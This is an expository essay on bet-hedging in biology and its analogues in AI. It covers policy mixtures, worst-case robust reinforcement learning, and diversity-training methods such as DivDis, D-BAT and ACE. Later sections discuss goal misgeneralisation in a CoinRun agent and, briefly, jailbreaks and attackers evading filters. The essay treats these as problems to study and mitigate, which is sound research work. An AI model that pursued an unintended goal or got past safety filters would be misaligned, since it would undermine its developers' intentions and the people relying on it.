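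Theory predicts that cells should switch between states about as often as their environment changes. Acar, Mettetal and van Oudenaarden tested this in yeast, in an experiment summarised in the blog post *Stochastic Phenotype Switching to Counteract Fluctuations in the Environment* (2008). They altered the gene network that yeast uses to digest the sugar galactose, so that cells switched at random between an "on" and an "off" state, and arranged for each state to grow faster in a different environment. A fast-switching strain outgrew a slow-switching one when the environment changed often, and the reverse happened when it changed rarely.

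The researchers chose both the strains and the environments, so the experiment isolates the effect of the switching rate better than any field study could. For the same reason, it gives no information about how natural yeast acquired its switching rates.

Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, watched random switching evolve. They grew 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in glass vessels for 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken broth. A round ended when a line produced cells whose colonies looked different from the one that had founded the round. The researchers started the next round from a single colony of the new kind and left the rest behind, so whatever type had been common had a fitness of zero at every transfer.

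At first, each new appearance came from a new mutation. Then, in two of the 12 lines, a genotype emerged whose cells switched a sugary outer capsule on and off, so it made both clear and opaque colonies. It could produce a different colony in every round without waiting for a mutation, and in both lines it lasted for the remaining seven rounds. Switching did not evolve in any of the control lines, which had to keep their original appearance. The team also repeated the selection on one of the switching genotypes but did not count its clear and opaque forms as new. Mutants with other appearances then replaced it every time, so it had survived because it switched, not because it grew faster.

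The researchers sequenced that genotype and found nine mutations, the last of which was enough to cause the switching. This mutation also caused switching in the original strain, but there it was harmful. Switching evolved again in 3 of 36 attempts starting from the immediate ancestor, which already carried the other eight mutations, but in none of 138 starting from the original strain. So whether hedging evolves can depend on a lineage's history as well as its environment.

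This experiment is the most direct evidence that selection can produce bet-hedging, but its design was unusually favourable to it. Each round was founded from one colony, so the switching genotype never had to compete with the faster-growing types that had appeared alongside it, and its slower growth did not count against it. Beaumont and colleagues say that those types would have eliminated it without this bottleneck. The mutation had also become common enough to notice because it raised growth in still broth, an immediate advantage unrelated to future rounds. The closest natural parallel is a microbe inside a host, where the immune system attacks the forms it has already encountered. Many disease-causing microbes switch their surface molecules at random.

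### Cells that give up on a new sugar

Yeast prefers glucose to maltose. When researchers move genetically identical cells from glucose to maltose, some resume growth after a few hours, while others remain arrested throughout an experiment lasting about a day. The arrested cells had been growing faster than the others before the switch, and they start growing again when glucose returns. In *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy*, George, Wingreen and Reddy (2025) take these measurements from earlier work and ask whether evolution would keep this mixture of "recoverers" and "arresters".

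Their answer comes from a model in which the environment switches at random between a preferred and a less preferred sugar. The population can adjust its mix of cell types quickly while the preferred sugar lasts, but cannot change it after the switch. Types that grow faster on the preferred sugar take longer to recover after the switch. In the simulations, the best population never contained more than two types. When it contained two, one was always a complete arrester, which never grows on the less preferred sugar.

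The simplest version of the model, in which every spell of maltose has the same length, shows how the balance works. Suppose there is one type of recoverer and one type of arrester. Let D be the advantage of a pure arrester population over a pure recoverer population during an average spell of glucose, as a difference in the logarithm of population size. Let M be the factor by which recoverers multiply during a spell of maltose. If r is the share of recoverers, the population gains −Dr from its growth on glucose, relative to having arresters only, and ln(1 − r + Mr) from its growth on maltose. Their sum is highest at

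r* = 1/D − 1/(M − 1)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With D = 2, meaning that arresters would grow about 7.4 times as much on glucose, and M = 16, the best share of recoverers is 43%. If recoverers only quadruple on maltose, it falls to 17%. However fast they multiply there, it never exceeds 50%, because each extra recoverer costs the same amount of growth on glucose but adds less and less to the logarithm of growth on maltose.

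In the full model, a single intermediate type does better than a mix if the trade-off between fast growth and quick recovery is gentle enough, just as a good enough generalist does in the rainfall example.

The support for this account is indirect. George and colleagues derive the trade-off from a simplified model of metabolism, in which the enzymes that speed up growth on one sugar interfere with using the other. The theory predicts how the share of recoverers varies with the time they take to recover, and existing data from wild strains, laboratory-evolved strains and different growth conditions fit the prediction. This fit makes bet-hedging a good explanation of the mixture, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment in which the mixture evolved under a known schedule of sugars.

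### Seeds that wait in the soil

Desert annuals provide the best evidence from outside the laboratory. The University of Arizona has followed these plants at Tumamoc Hill for decades, and the Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* summarises 21 years of the data. Reproduction varies with rainfall during the growing season, much more in some species than in others. In theory, the species with the most variable success should keep more of their seeds dormant, and they do. A comparison between species cannot rule out every other difference among them as the explanation, but it does test a prediction that could easily have failed.

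Gremer and Venable tested this more exactly in *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants* (2014). They used the long-term records to estimate the best germination fraction for each of 12 species, and found that delayed germination qualified as bet-hedging in all of them. The predicted fractions were close to the observed ones only when the model included crowding. Seedlings compete in a good year, so each additional seed that germinates adds fewer new seeds than it would in a model without crowding.

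Some of the apparent hedging may be forecasting. A seed that sprouts after heavy rain but not after a light shower is responding to a cue about the season ahead. Gremer, Kimball and Venable, in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, studied the timing of germination within and between years in 12 species and concluded that the plants both forecast and hedge. Their forecasts help, but are imperfect enough that hedging is still worthwhile. Simons (2014) argues that we should expect this combination because environmental variation is only partly predictable. Biologists have nevertheless mostly studied the two strategies separately.

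In an earlier field study, published in 2009, Simons compared how much germination time varies in *Lobelia inflata*, a North American herb, with how much variation the environment would justify. Simons had seedlings emerge in 70 intervals over five seasons and recorded which survived. The best time to germinate changed drastically from one season to the next, and a single season could have several good periods with bad ones between them. These fluctuations were large enough to explain how widely individual plants spread their germination.

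### Other reasons for identical individuals to differ

Variation can be noise. A cell may contain only a few copies of the molecules that control a gene, so chance alone makes some cells produce more of a protein than others, and removing this variation might do more harm than good. Seeds from one plant can also sprout at different times because they landed in slightly different soil. In both cases, the variation might help in a bad year even if it didn't evolve for that purpose.

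Division of labour is another possibility. In *Self-destructive cooperation mediated by phenotypic noise* (2008), Ackermann and colleagues describe *Salmonella* bacteria in the gut. A minority invade the gut wall and mostly die there, but the inflammation they cause suppresses competing microbes, which benefits the genetically identical cells that stayed behind. Both types are useful at the same time in the same host, so, unlike a hedge, this arrangement would benefit the population even if conditions never changed.

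Variety that passes from parent to offspring can spread even in a constant environment. Carja and Plotkin (2017), in *The evolutionary advantage of heritable phenotypic heterogeneity*, modelled a gene that allows several states but has the same average fitness as its rival. If offspring tend to keep their parent's state, the descendants of cells in a good state tend to share it, and the gene spreads as they multiply. Stronger inheritance improves the gene's chances. When conditions alternated, a moderate amount of inheritance was best, because lineages also needed to switch out of a state that no longer suited the conditions. Slow growth in yeast and some forms of bacterial persistence last for several generations, but their heritability alone doesn't show that a changing environment favoured them.

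### How often the strict standard is met

It is well established that variation among genetically identical individuals can save a population. There is much less evidence that the variation evolved for that reason, and less still that organisms produce it at the best rate. Simons (2011), in *Modes of response to environmental change and the elusive empirical evidence*, reviewed more than 100 studies of possible bet-hedging in 16 phyla (major groups of organisms). This range suggests that the strategy is widespread, but most of the studies offered only the weaker kinds of evidence. Levy and colleagues note that only four cases met the review's most stringent criteria.

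Simons ranked the evidence for hedging in six grades. The lowest is a description of a trait that could be a hedge. The second is a measurement of how the relevant environment varies, the third is a sign that the amount of variety has a genetic basis, and the fourth is proof that the types differ in fitness. The fifth requires an experiment in which variety raises geometric mean fitness under changing conditions, and the sixth requires the observed amount of variety to match the predicted optimum.

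Individual fruit flies differ in how strongly they approach light, and light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland than in Kenya. Strains from the two countries differ in how much this attraction varies from fly to fly, even after living in the same laboratory. This makes a plausible case for bet-hedging, but *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* places the result in the lowest three grades of evidence, because the experiments did not establish that a fly's attraction to light affects its fitness.

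Some plausible cases of hedging fail when tested. Annual killifish live in pools that dry out, and their eggs wait in the mud for the next rains, much as a desert plant's seeds do. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* found that the eggs' development rates were not more varied where the rains were less reliable, although hedging would be expected to produce that pattern.

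Even organisms that really do hedge may not evolve the switching rate that best protects their population. Libby and Ratcliff (2016) modelled organisms that switch at random between two types. Each disaster hit one type, and the next disaster tended to hit the same type again. Competition for limited resources was constant, while the worst runs of disasters were rare. The switching rate that won the competition was among the worst for long-term survival, and it eventually drove the populations extinct.

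## Which parts of the biological argument carry over to AI

A population of plants and a fleet of AI systems are alike in that each consists of many copies of a design, all of which may meet conditions that the design does not suit. They differ in how much harm one failure does and who is harmed. The case for bet-hedging in AI therefore depends on whether the conditions that make it beneficial for organisms also hold for software.

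### Generating bets and filtering them

Lehman and colleagues make the strongest case that AI developers can learn from evolution here. They start from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can attach probabilities to events, and what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, where they can't. In an example from John Kay and Mervyn King, nobody could have put a probability on the invention of the wheel beforehand, because describing the wheel well enough to do so would have meant inventing it.

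According to Lehman and colleagues, the standard mathematics of machine learning does not account for such events. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding good results, usually assumes that the policy will operate in the environment it was trained in. Researchers can relax this assumption in many ways, such as by adding noise to a robot's sensors, but they still have to decide in advance what may vary. Training on noisy camera images does little to prepare a policy for a kind of vehicle that did not exist at the time. Lehman and colleagues call this approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect as many problems as they can, add the ones they can imagine, train a single policy on all of them and hope that it copes with whatever they missed.

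Evolution works by "diversify-and-filter". Organisms keep diversifying, so many ways of living exist at any time, and each is in effect a bet on what the future will be like. Lineages whose bets fail eventually disappear. New adaptations in one species also test other species' bets by creating unforeseen problems for them. Evolution can change almost any part of an organism, including how it learns. Zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, although their ancestors had never lived there.

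This is a good argument for variety, but it has gaps. The mussel example is subject to survivorship bias, because species that arrived in ballast water and died attract less attention. Even trilobites, which lasted more than 200 million years, went extinct. Evolution has made life as a whole much more robust than any one species, whereas developers want the particular system they release to work.

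The filter is also hard to copy. If it operates after release, every policy it discards has already failed in real use. Filtering during testing requires someone to invent the tests, and so to anticipate the conditions the system might face. Lehman and colleagues accept this limitation in one proposal, which trains many different solutions to ordinary conditions and then discards those that fail on unusual cases devised by people or language models.

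Bet-hedging in the strict sense is mostly a response to risk, not to Knightian uncertainty, in which probabilities can't be assigned. Desert plants hedge against drought, which their ancestors met many times, by leaving some seeds dormant, and the best share of dormant seeds depends on how often droughts occur. When developers can't assign a probability to a distribution shift, the broader evolutionary argument may still justify keeping alternative policies, but they can't use the mathematics of bet-hedging to decide which ones to keep or in what proportions.

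The evidence that the approach would work in AI is thin. Lehman and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether simulated evolution produces robustness to the unforeseen. They also support their criticism of machine learning with failures of models from 2024 and earlier, which they acknowledge are "a moving target". Not everyone accepts that mathematical models must leave out unknown unknowns. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes a model in which an agent becomes aware of new possibilities as it learns, and proves a limit on the agent's losses that is competitive with the limits for methods that never face such surprises.

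### Do payoffs multiply or add?

A lineage that loses 90% of its members this year has a tenth as many parents next year. In most work that AI systems do, losses don't compound this way. A translation system that garbles one page can still translate the next page just as well. The results add up across pages, so the plain average matters, and a steadier system with a lower average is worse unless its users value steadiness for its own sake.

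When payoffs do multiply, AI agents, like gamblers, can stake too much on favourable bets. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an agent stakes a share of its wealth on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. In the long run, the agent's wealth grows fastest if it stakes a quarter of it on each toss, and shrinks if it stakes more than half. Agents trained with a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm did better than those that staked everything, but they still lost money.

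Their other example is a delivery robot that earns 90 points per trip by a direct route or 80 by a safe one. On each direct trip, there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, but a robot that always takes it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. An ordinary average can account for this, without the geometric mean, if it is taken over the robot's total earnings during its working life instead of over each trip separately. By that measure, the safe route is better from the 23rd trip onwards. If the owner can replace a destroyed robot for less than about 910 points, the direct route is better because the loss no longer ends the earnings.

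Several methods train agents to take long-run growth into account. The method in *Beyond expected value* (2025) maximises a weighted sum of expected reward and the growth rate along a single run. Baumann and colleagues report that it learned a winning strategy for the coin game and beat a standard method on simple control tasks. However, it produces one prudent policy rather than a diverse set. When payoffs multiply, there is reason to reduce variance, but a single policy can often do that by staking less.

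Probabilities of success can also multiply across the steps of a task. If any error ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Mixing policies within a task can make this worse. Suppose that only one of two policies works in the new conditions, and that a task needs ten correct steps in a row. An agent that chooses between them at random at every step completes about one task in 1,000, while one that chooses once per task, much as a seed keeps one form for life, completes half.

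### Do all copies face the same shock?

AI systems often meet this condition more fully than organisms do. Training usually evaluates a policy on its own, as Lehman and colleagues point out, but developers then release many copies of it. A rare kind of weather could make hundreds of self-driving cars fail on the same day. A jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to ignore its restrictions, may work on every copy of the model. Lenders made a similar error before the mortgage crisis of 2007, when they assumed that defaults on high-risk loans would not become highly correlated.

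Many surprises are local, however. One car may meet a fallen branch and another a burst water pipe, but a large fleet already averages over such events, so mixing policies adds little. Likewise, according to Starrfelt and Kokko, organisms that spread their offspring over many habitats need other hedges less. A developer can get some of this benefit by first releasing an update to 5% of a fleet, which limits how many cars a new flaw can affect.

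The benefit of variety also goes to whoever bears the group's combined losses. A plant with the wrong form for the year does badly even if its lineage prospers. Similarly, a hospital with one diagnostic model gains little accuracy when other hospitals buy different ones. A health service or an insurer therefore has more reason than any single hospital to pay for variety.

### Is there a cue that makes switching better?

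When a signal reliably predicts which form will do well, Starrfelt and Kokko expect organisms to evolve plasticity, the ability to develop differently in different conditions, instead of hedging. Software has a large advantage over a seed that cannot become dormant again after sprouting, because a program can change policy in a fraction of a second and change back if the new policy does worse. In the rainfall model, even following a forecast that is right 65% of the time beats mixing. A system that can tell which policy suits the conditions should therefore keep several and use the one that does.

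A signal that conditions are new is less informative than a signal about what to do. Lehman and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible from deadly mushrooms by the size and thickness of their caps, and then finds an unknown species that resembles the edible ones. Recognising the species as new is a good reason to leave it alone, but doesn't show which of several rules for choosing mushrooms is right. The agent loses little by leaving a mushroom uneaten, but a car in fast traffic has no equally safe way to do nothing, and the right response may depend on details missing from its training.

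### Would one cautious policy do as well?

A single robust policy can protect against dangers that nobody has anticipated. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that carries more fuel than its route requires, which helps in many emergencies. This approach is called conservative bet-hedging. Its advantage in AI is that developers need to test only one policy.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a cautious policy of this kind. Its agent chooses repeatedly between two options. One pays 1 point with probability 0.7, and the other pays 1 point with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying option also carries a chance of losing 1,000 points. The agent learns the ordinary payoffs from experience, but it doesn't estimate how likely it is to be in a risky world, and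 it picks the option with the best worst-case value. Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky and update it as they learn. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in.

| Worlds in the test | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
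| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right expectations and far better than one with the wrong expectations. In mostly safe worlds, its caution lost it a lot of reward. An agent that takes the poorer option 99 times has a regret of 39.6.

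Aryal and colleagues also tested Bayesian agents that draw a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and act on it. When these agents wrongly expected a safe world, their catastrophe rate was 64.5%, almost the same as without the random draws, so random choice gives little protection if the probabilities behind it are wrong. When their expectations were right, the rate was 7.5%, compared with 4% without the random draws. The worst-case agent was safe only from a danger that the researchers had included among its hypotheses.

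A single cautious policy is therefore a serious alternative to a mixture, especially when caution loses little of the system's value. A mixture has more to offer when being cautious everywhere would lose most of that value, or when no single policy can handle all the plausible conditions.

### One survivor or one failure

Biological lineages and AI systems differ most in how many of their parts can fail before the whole does. A lineage survives if any one of its types survives. Suppose a lineage has 20 types, and a disaster has a 90% chance of wiping out each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 die is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the lineage has about an 88% chance of surviving. If all its members were the same type, that chance would be only 10%.

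Diversity makes it less likely that all policies fail together but more likely that at least one does, and in AI safety, one bad policy may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each of 20 independent policies has a 1% chance of doing serious harm. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 20 identical copies of one policy, the chance stays at 1%, but all 20 fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.2 in both cases.

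The better choice depends on how many failures amount to a disaster:

| Failures needed for a disaster | 20 independent policies | 20 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18% | 1% |
| At least 2 | 1.7% | 1% |
| At least 3 | 0.1% | 1% |

Diversity is valuable when people can recover from a few failures but not from failure everywhere at once. For example, if diagnostic systems fail at two hospitals, others nearby may be able to take their patients. But diversity is dangerous when a single failure is irreversible, as when an AI system helps someone release an engineered virus. Biologists can usually ignore this problem because a failed type mainly harms its own lineage, whereas a failed AI policy can harm people who gain nothing from the variety.

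These figures hold only if the policies fail independently and each acts on its own. Policies trained on similar data tend to share errors, which moves the results for a diverse group towards those for identical copies. If a system instead acts only when all 20 policies agree, it takes a harmful action only if all of them are wrong at once. But if each policy independently objects to 1% of good actions, the system will block 18% of good actions, which is acceptable when stopping does little harm.

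### Choosing at random against the worst case

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, give a separate argument for random choice that does not require multiplied payoffs. They study policies that choose between two treatments on the basis of past results, which may be out of date. The data might come from an older version of a vaccine, for instance. For patients of a given kind, let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average outcomes of the two treatments in the data, and let α be the total amount by which average outcomes may since have shifted. If a policy gives treatment 1 with probability π, its value in the worst case is

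πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀ − α × max(π, 1 − π)

The worst shift falls entirely on the treatment the policy uses more. A fixed choice therefore loses the full α, while a fifty-fifty choice loses only α/2 because half the patients receive the treatment that has not become worse.

If there is no shift, α is zero and always choosing the better treatment is best. The formula implies that tossing a coin has the higher worst-case value only when the gap between μ₁ and μ₀ is smaller than α. Suppose the treatments succeed in 60% and 55% of cases and α is 10 percentage points. In the worst case, the better treatment succeeds in 50% of cases and a coin toss in 52.5%. If the weaker treatment succeeds in only 40% of cases, the coin toss has a worst case of 45%, so always choosing the better treatment is best. An uneven mixture such as 70 to 30 never has a higher worst-case value than both of these options, because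 that value changes linearly with the probability of choosing a treatment on either side of one half.

The advantage disappears if both treatments can become worse by the full α at once. It also applies only to the worst case. If the shift is equally likely to hit either treatment, a fixed choice and a coin toss both lose α/2 on average, so the treatment that was better in the data remains the better choice. The argument is most convincing when an opponent chooses the shift. Someone trying to get past a filter could study a fixed rule and defeat it every time, whereas a random choice between two rules might stop half the attempts, though this helps little if the attacker can try again.

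### When hedging should pay

For a system that has to act without further information, keeping and using a mixture of policies is most likely to pay when:

- large losses compound or are hard to recover from, so that steadier results justify a lower average;
- the same shift can hit many copies at once, and the alternatives do not all fail under it;
- no cue shows in time which policy suits the new conditions;
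- no single policy does tolerably well across those conditions at a lower cost;
- one working policy is enough to preserve most of the value, and people can contain the harm from those that fail.

Choosing randomly between two options can also help when the worst case matters more than the average and the gap between the options is smaller than the shift that might affect either one.

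## Training several hypotheses that fit the same data

A mixture of policies protects against a shift only if some of them still work after it, and networks trained separately tend to learn the same shortcut. Several researchers have therefore changed the training to make the hypotheses differ. The system first learns hypotheses that all fit the labelled training data but give different answers on unlabelled data from the new conditions. It then uses a little extra information, such as a few labels, to choose among them.

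Unlabelled data make the search manageable. A flexible network can represent an enormous number of rules that fit its training data, but Lee and colleagues treat two rules as the same hypothesis if they give the same answer on every unlabelled example from the new conditions. Unlike a desert plant, which hedges against weather it has not yet experienced, developers using these methods need examples from the new conditions before they train the hypotheses, though they don't need the correct answers.

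### Independent answers or opposite answers

The 2022 method of Lee and colleagues, DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), gives one network several output heads. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

Σ L_fit(f_i) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(f_i)

The first term is each head's error on the labelled examples. The second is the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads on the unlabelled examples. The third keeps the proportions of a head's answers close to what the developers expect, because a head could otherwise differ from another head by labelling every new animal a cow. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

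Mutual information here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often each pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur if the heads answered independently:

L_MI(f_i, f_j) = D_KL( p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) ‖ p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j) )

If two heads each call half of the new photographs cows and agree on half of the photographs, the mutual information between their answers is zero. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, if they agree on all of the photographs or disagree on all of them. Lee and colleagues wanted total disagreement to score as high as total agreement, since a head that reverses every answer of another head still relies on the same feature.

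Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, made the opposite choice. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first model in the ordinary way and then trains a second to fit the labelled data while contradicting the first on the new data as often as possible. With two classes, the penalty for a new example is

A = −ln[ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. If both models give class 1 a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it only 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20.

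D-BAT is based on a worst-case argument. If some rule is right in both the old and the new conditions, that rule fits the training data. The first model's error on the new data therefore cannot be larger than its largest disagreement there with any rule that fits the training data. The second model is an attempt to find the rule that disagrees most. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried to train both models together, but this was unstable, so they train them one after the other.

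### What DivDis achieved

Lee and colleagues tested their method on Waterbirds, a collection of images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. They removed every training image in which the bird and the background did not match, so either cue predicted the label perfectly. The unlabelled images included all four combinations of bird type and background. The table gives each method's accuracy on all test images and on the combination where it did worst.

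| Method | Average accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.5% | 7.0% |
| Group DRO, which trains for the worst-off group | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| DivDis, better of two heads | 87.6% | 82.4% |

Choosing the better of two independently trained networks gave only 36.0% on the worst combination. The second stage helps little unless the first produces hypotheses that really differ.

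The gain was much smaller on a shortcut that arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, and a classifier can learn to look for the drain. On patients without a drain, standard training scored 0.717 and DivDis scored 0.737, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The researchers had also sampled the unlabelled X-rays so that images with and without drains were equally common, which requires someone to suspect the shortcut beforehand. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, where the shift occurred naturally, DivDis classified 90.4% correctly, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method.

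### How many labels it takes to choose

DivDis can choose among its heads using labels for the examples where they differ most, or for a random sample. In the test with digits and vehicles, one label was enough to choose a head when the system selected which image to label. On Waterbirds, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that used 128 labels to retrain a network. A person can also choose a head without new labels, by looking at heat maps that show which part of a training image each head relies on and picking the head that relies on the right part.

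Lee and colleagues also derive a bound for random labels. Let N be the number of heads, Δ the gap between the error rates of the best and second-best heads, and δ the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sampling error, limits the chance that a head's measured error is off by more than Δ/2 to 2e^(−mΔ²/2), where m is the number of labels. If no head's measurement is off by that much, the best head wins. Adding up the chances for all N heads and setting the total equal to δ gives

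m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²

Choosing between two heads with error rates of 10% and 60%, with an acceptable 5% risk of choosing wrongly, requires m = 2 × (1.39 + 3.00)/0.25, which rounds up to 36 labels. With 20 heads and the same gap, the number rises only to 54. The size of the gap matters far more, since choosing between two heads whose error rates differ by 10 points requires 877 labels.

The bound is conservative when one hypothesis is exactly right. If two heads disagree on half of the new images and one head is always correct, a single labeled image on which they disagree is enough to identify the correct head. Five random images have a 97% chance of including one.

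### How often the hypotheses differ

DivDis and D-BAT each make a hidden assumption about the share of new cases on which the concepts differ. Daniels and colleagues express this share as the mix rate. With two concepts, the mix rate equals one minus Benoit and colleagues' spurious ratio, so it is 0.5 when the concepts are paired at random and 1 when every pairing is reversed.

Ideally, the correct pair of hypotheses, one reading the digit and the other recognising the vehicle, would receive the lowest loss. Daniels and colleagues prove that D-BAT meets this condition only at a mix rate of 1. DivDis meets it only at the rate that independent answers would produce, which is 0.5 when both concepts divide the cases evenly. If each concept puts 90% of cases in the positive class, independent answers would differ on 18% of them.

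At a mix rate of 0.1, the correct digit and vehicle hypotheses agree on 90% of the new images. The mutual information between them is about 0.37, so DivDis can reduce its loss by making the heads differ on images where the digit and vehicle indicate the same label. D-BAT penalises the correct pair on all of those images. Both methods therefore pull at least one head away from a concept it might otherwise have learned.

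### ACE: disagreeing on some cases only

The method of Daniels and colleagues, ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"), requires disagreement on only a fraction of the new cases. Developers set a lower bound on the mix rate, and for two heads and two classes the training goes as follows:

1. Both heads learn to fit the labelled data.
2. For each new example, the algorithm multiplies the heads' probabilities to find how likely they are to answer 0 and 1, and how likely they are to answer 1 and 0.
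3. It selects the examples with the highest probability of each kind of conflict. In a batch of 64 images with a lower bound of 0.5, that means 16 images of each kind. With a bound of 0.1, it means three.
4. It treats those conflicting answers as if they were true labels and trains both heads towards them. The other new examples have no effect.
5. It repeats this with further batches, raising the fraction gradually from zero to the bound.

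Small accidental differences between the heads therefore become large. Training towards definite answers also makes the heads confident, which tends to move the boundary between classes into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues expect the boundaries between human concepts to lie in such regions, so they expect a head to learn "bird" or "background" instead of a blend. They prove that the correct pair gets the lowest possible loss whenever the bound is no higher than the true rate of each kind of conflict.

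They compared the three methods on six datasets with complete correlations, at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. Four datasets contained images, one contained sentence pairs and one contained points on a plane. They scored each method by how much better it learned both concepts than standard training did, since either concept could be the intended one. With a bound of 0.5, ACE beat the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. With a bound of 0.1, it did best at a mix rate of 0.1 and became less accurate as the rate rose. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the proofs predict. ACE therefore tolerates a wider range of conditions than its predecessors, but no single setting was best at every mix rate.

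The original Waterbirds data provide a milder test, because about 5% of the training images show a bird against the background usually paired with the other type of bird. All the methods in this table were trained with bird labels only.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Bird accuracy, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
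| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

DivDis and the better version of ACE perform similarly at classifying birds. ACE is much better at learning the background as a separate concept, which would be useful to a developer who did not yet know whether the model should classify the bird or the background.

Choosing the bound is still difficult. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with many bounds and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. That loss predicted the true mix rate very well on artificial images but only moderately well on realistic ones. They also used the right answers to decide what counted as noticeably worse, and a developer facing new conditions would not have those answers.

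### An agent with two guesses about its goal

In reinforcement learning, the competing hypotheses can be about the goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. *CoinRun* defines goal misgeneralisation using two reward functions, the intended one R and a rival R′. The agent's policy is close to optimal for both in training, but in the new environments it remains close to optimal for R′ and is far from optimal for R.

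*CoinRun* also describes an attempt to solve the problem with an earlier version of ACE. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere. It received no reward there and stored images of what it saw. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two guesses about the reward, that it was for reaching the right-hand end or that it was for reaching the coin.

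A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two guesses about the reward. For another agent, the researchers planned to show a person two images, each typical of a high score under a different guess, and let the person pick one. This single choice identified the coin as the goal, and the agent then practised in the new levels with that guess as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
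|---|---|
| Simple rule that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that averages both guesses | 65.42% |
| Agent given the right guess | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the simple rule by only 3.6 points. Averaging the two guesses gave a margin of 9.9 points without any answer from a person, and the agent given the right guess had a margin of 16.2. In recordings, the latter agent turned back for a coin it had jumped over, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall at the end of the level, which supports the view that the goal had changed. But the comparison favours ACE, because its agent practised for 100,000 time steps in the new levels and the standard agent didn't practise there at all. The game also has just two obvious candidate goals, so two guesses could cover them. Averaging the guesses is sensible when an agent can pursue both goals together,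 but it gives much poorer guidance when they call for opposite actions.

Another remedy keeps only one policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training to minimise the largest expected regret in any environment. It proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when an agent approximately achieves the first aim but not when it approximately achieves the second. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training on varied levels, although they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret. Developers can skip the second stage with this approach, but the training environments must include some in which the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour.

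### How easily the methods fail

The most thorough criticism of this family of methods comes from Benoit and colleagues, who tested DivDis and D-BAT. They assumed the second stage always picks the best available hypothesis, so any failure they found means the set contained no good hypothesis.

They first varied the mix rate, which sets how digits and vehicles pair up in the unlabelled images. Each method did best at a particular mix rate, and its accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Changing the weight on disagreement or the number of hypotheses did not make up for the loss. At a mix rate near zero, both methods scored no better than chance, because the two rules then differ on almost none of the unlabelled images.

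They next varied the network's architecture and how it had first learned general visual features. On bird images and photographs of household objects, replacing the best choice with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. No choice was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, did not reliably predict which choices would do well.

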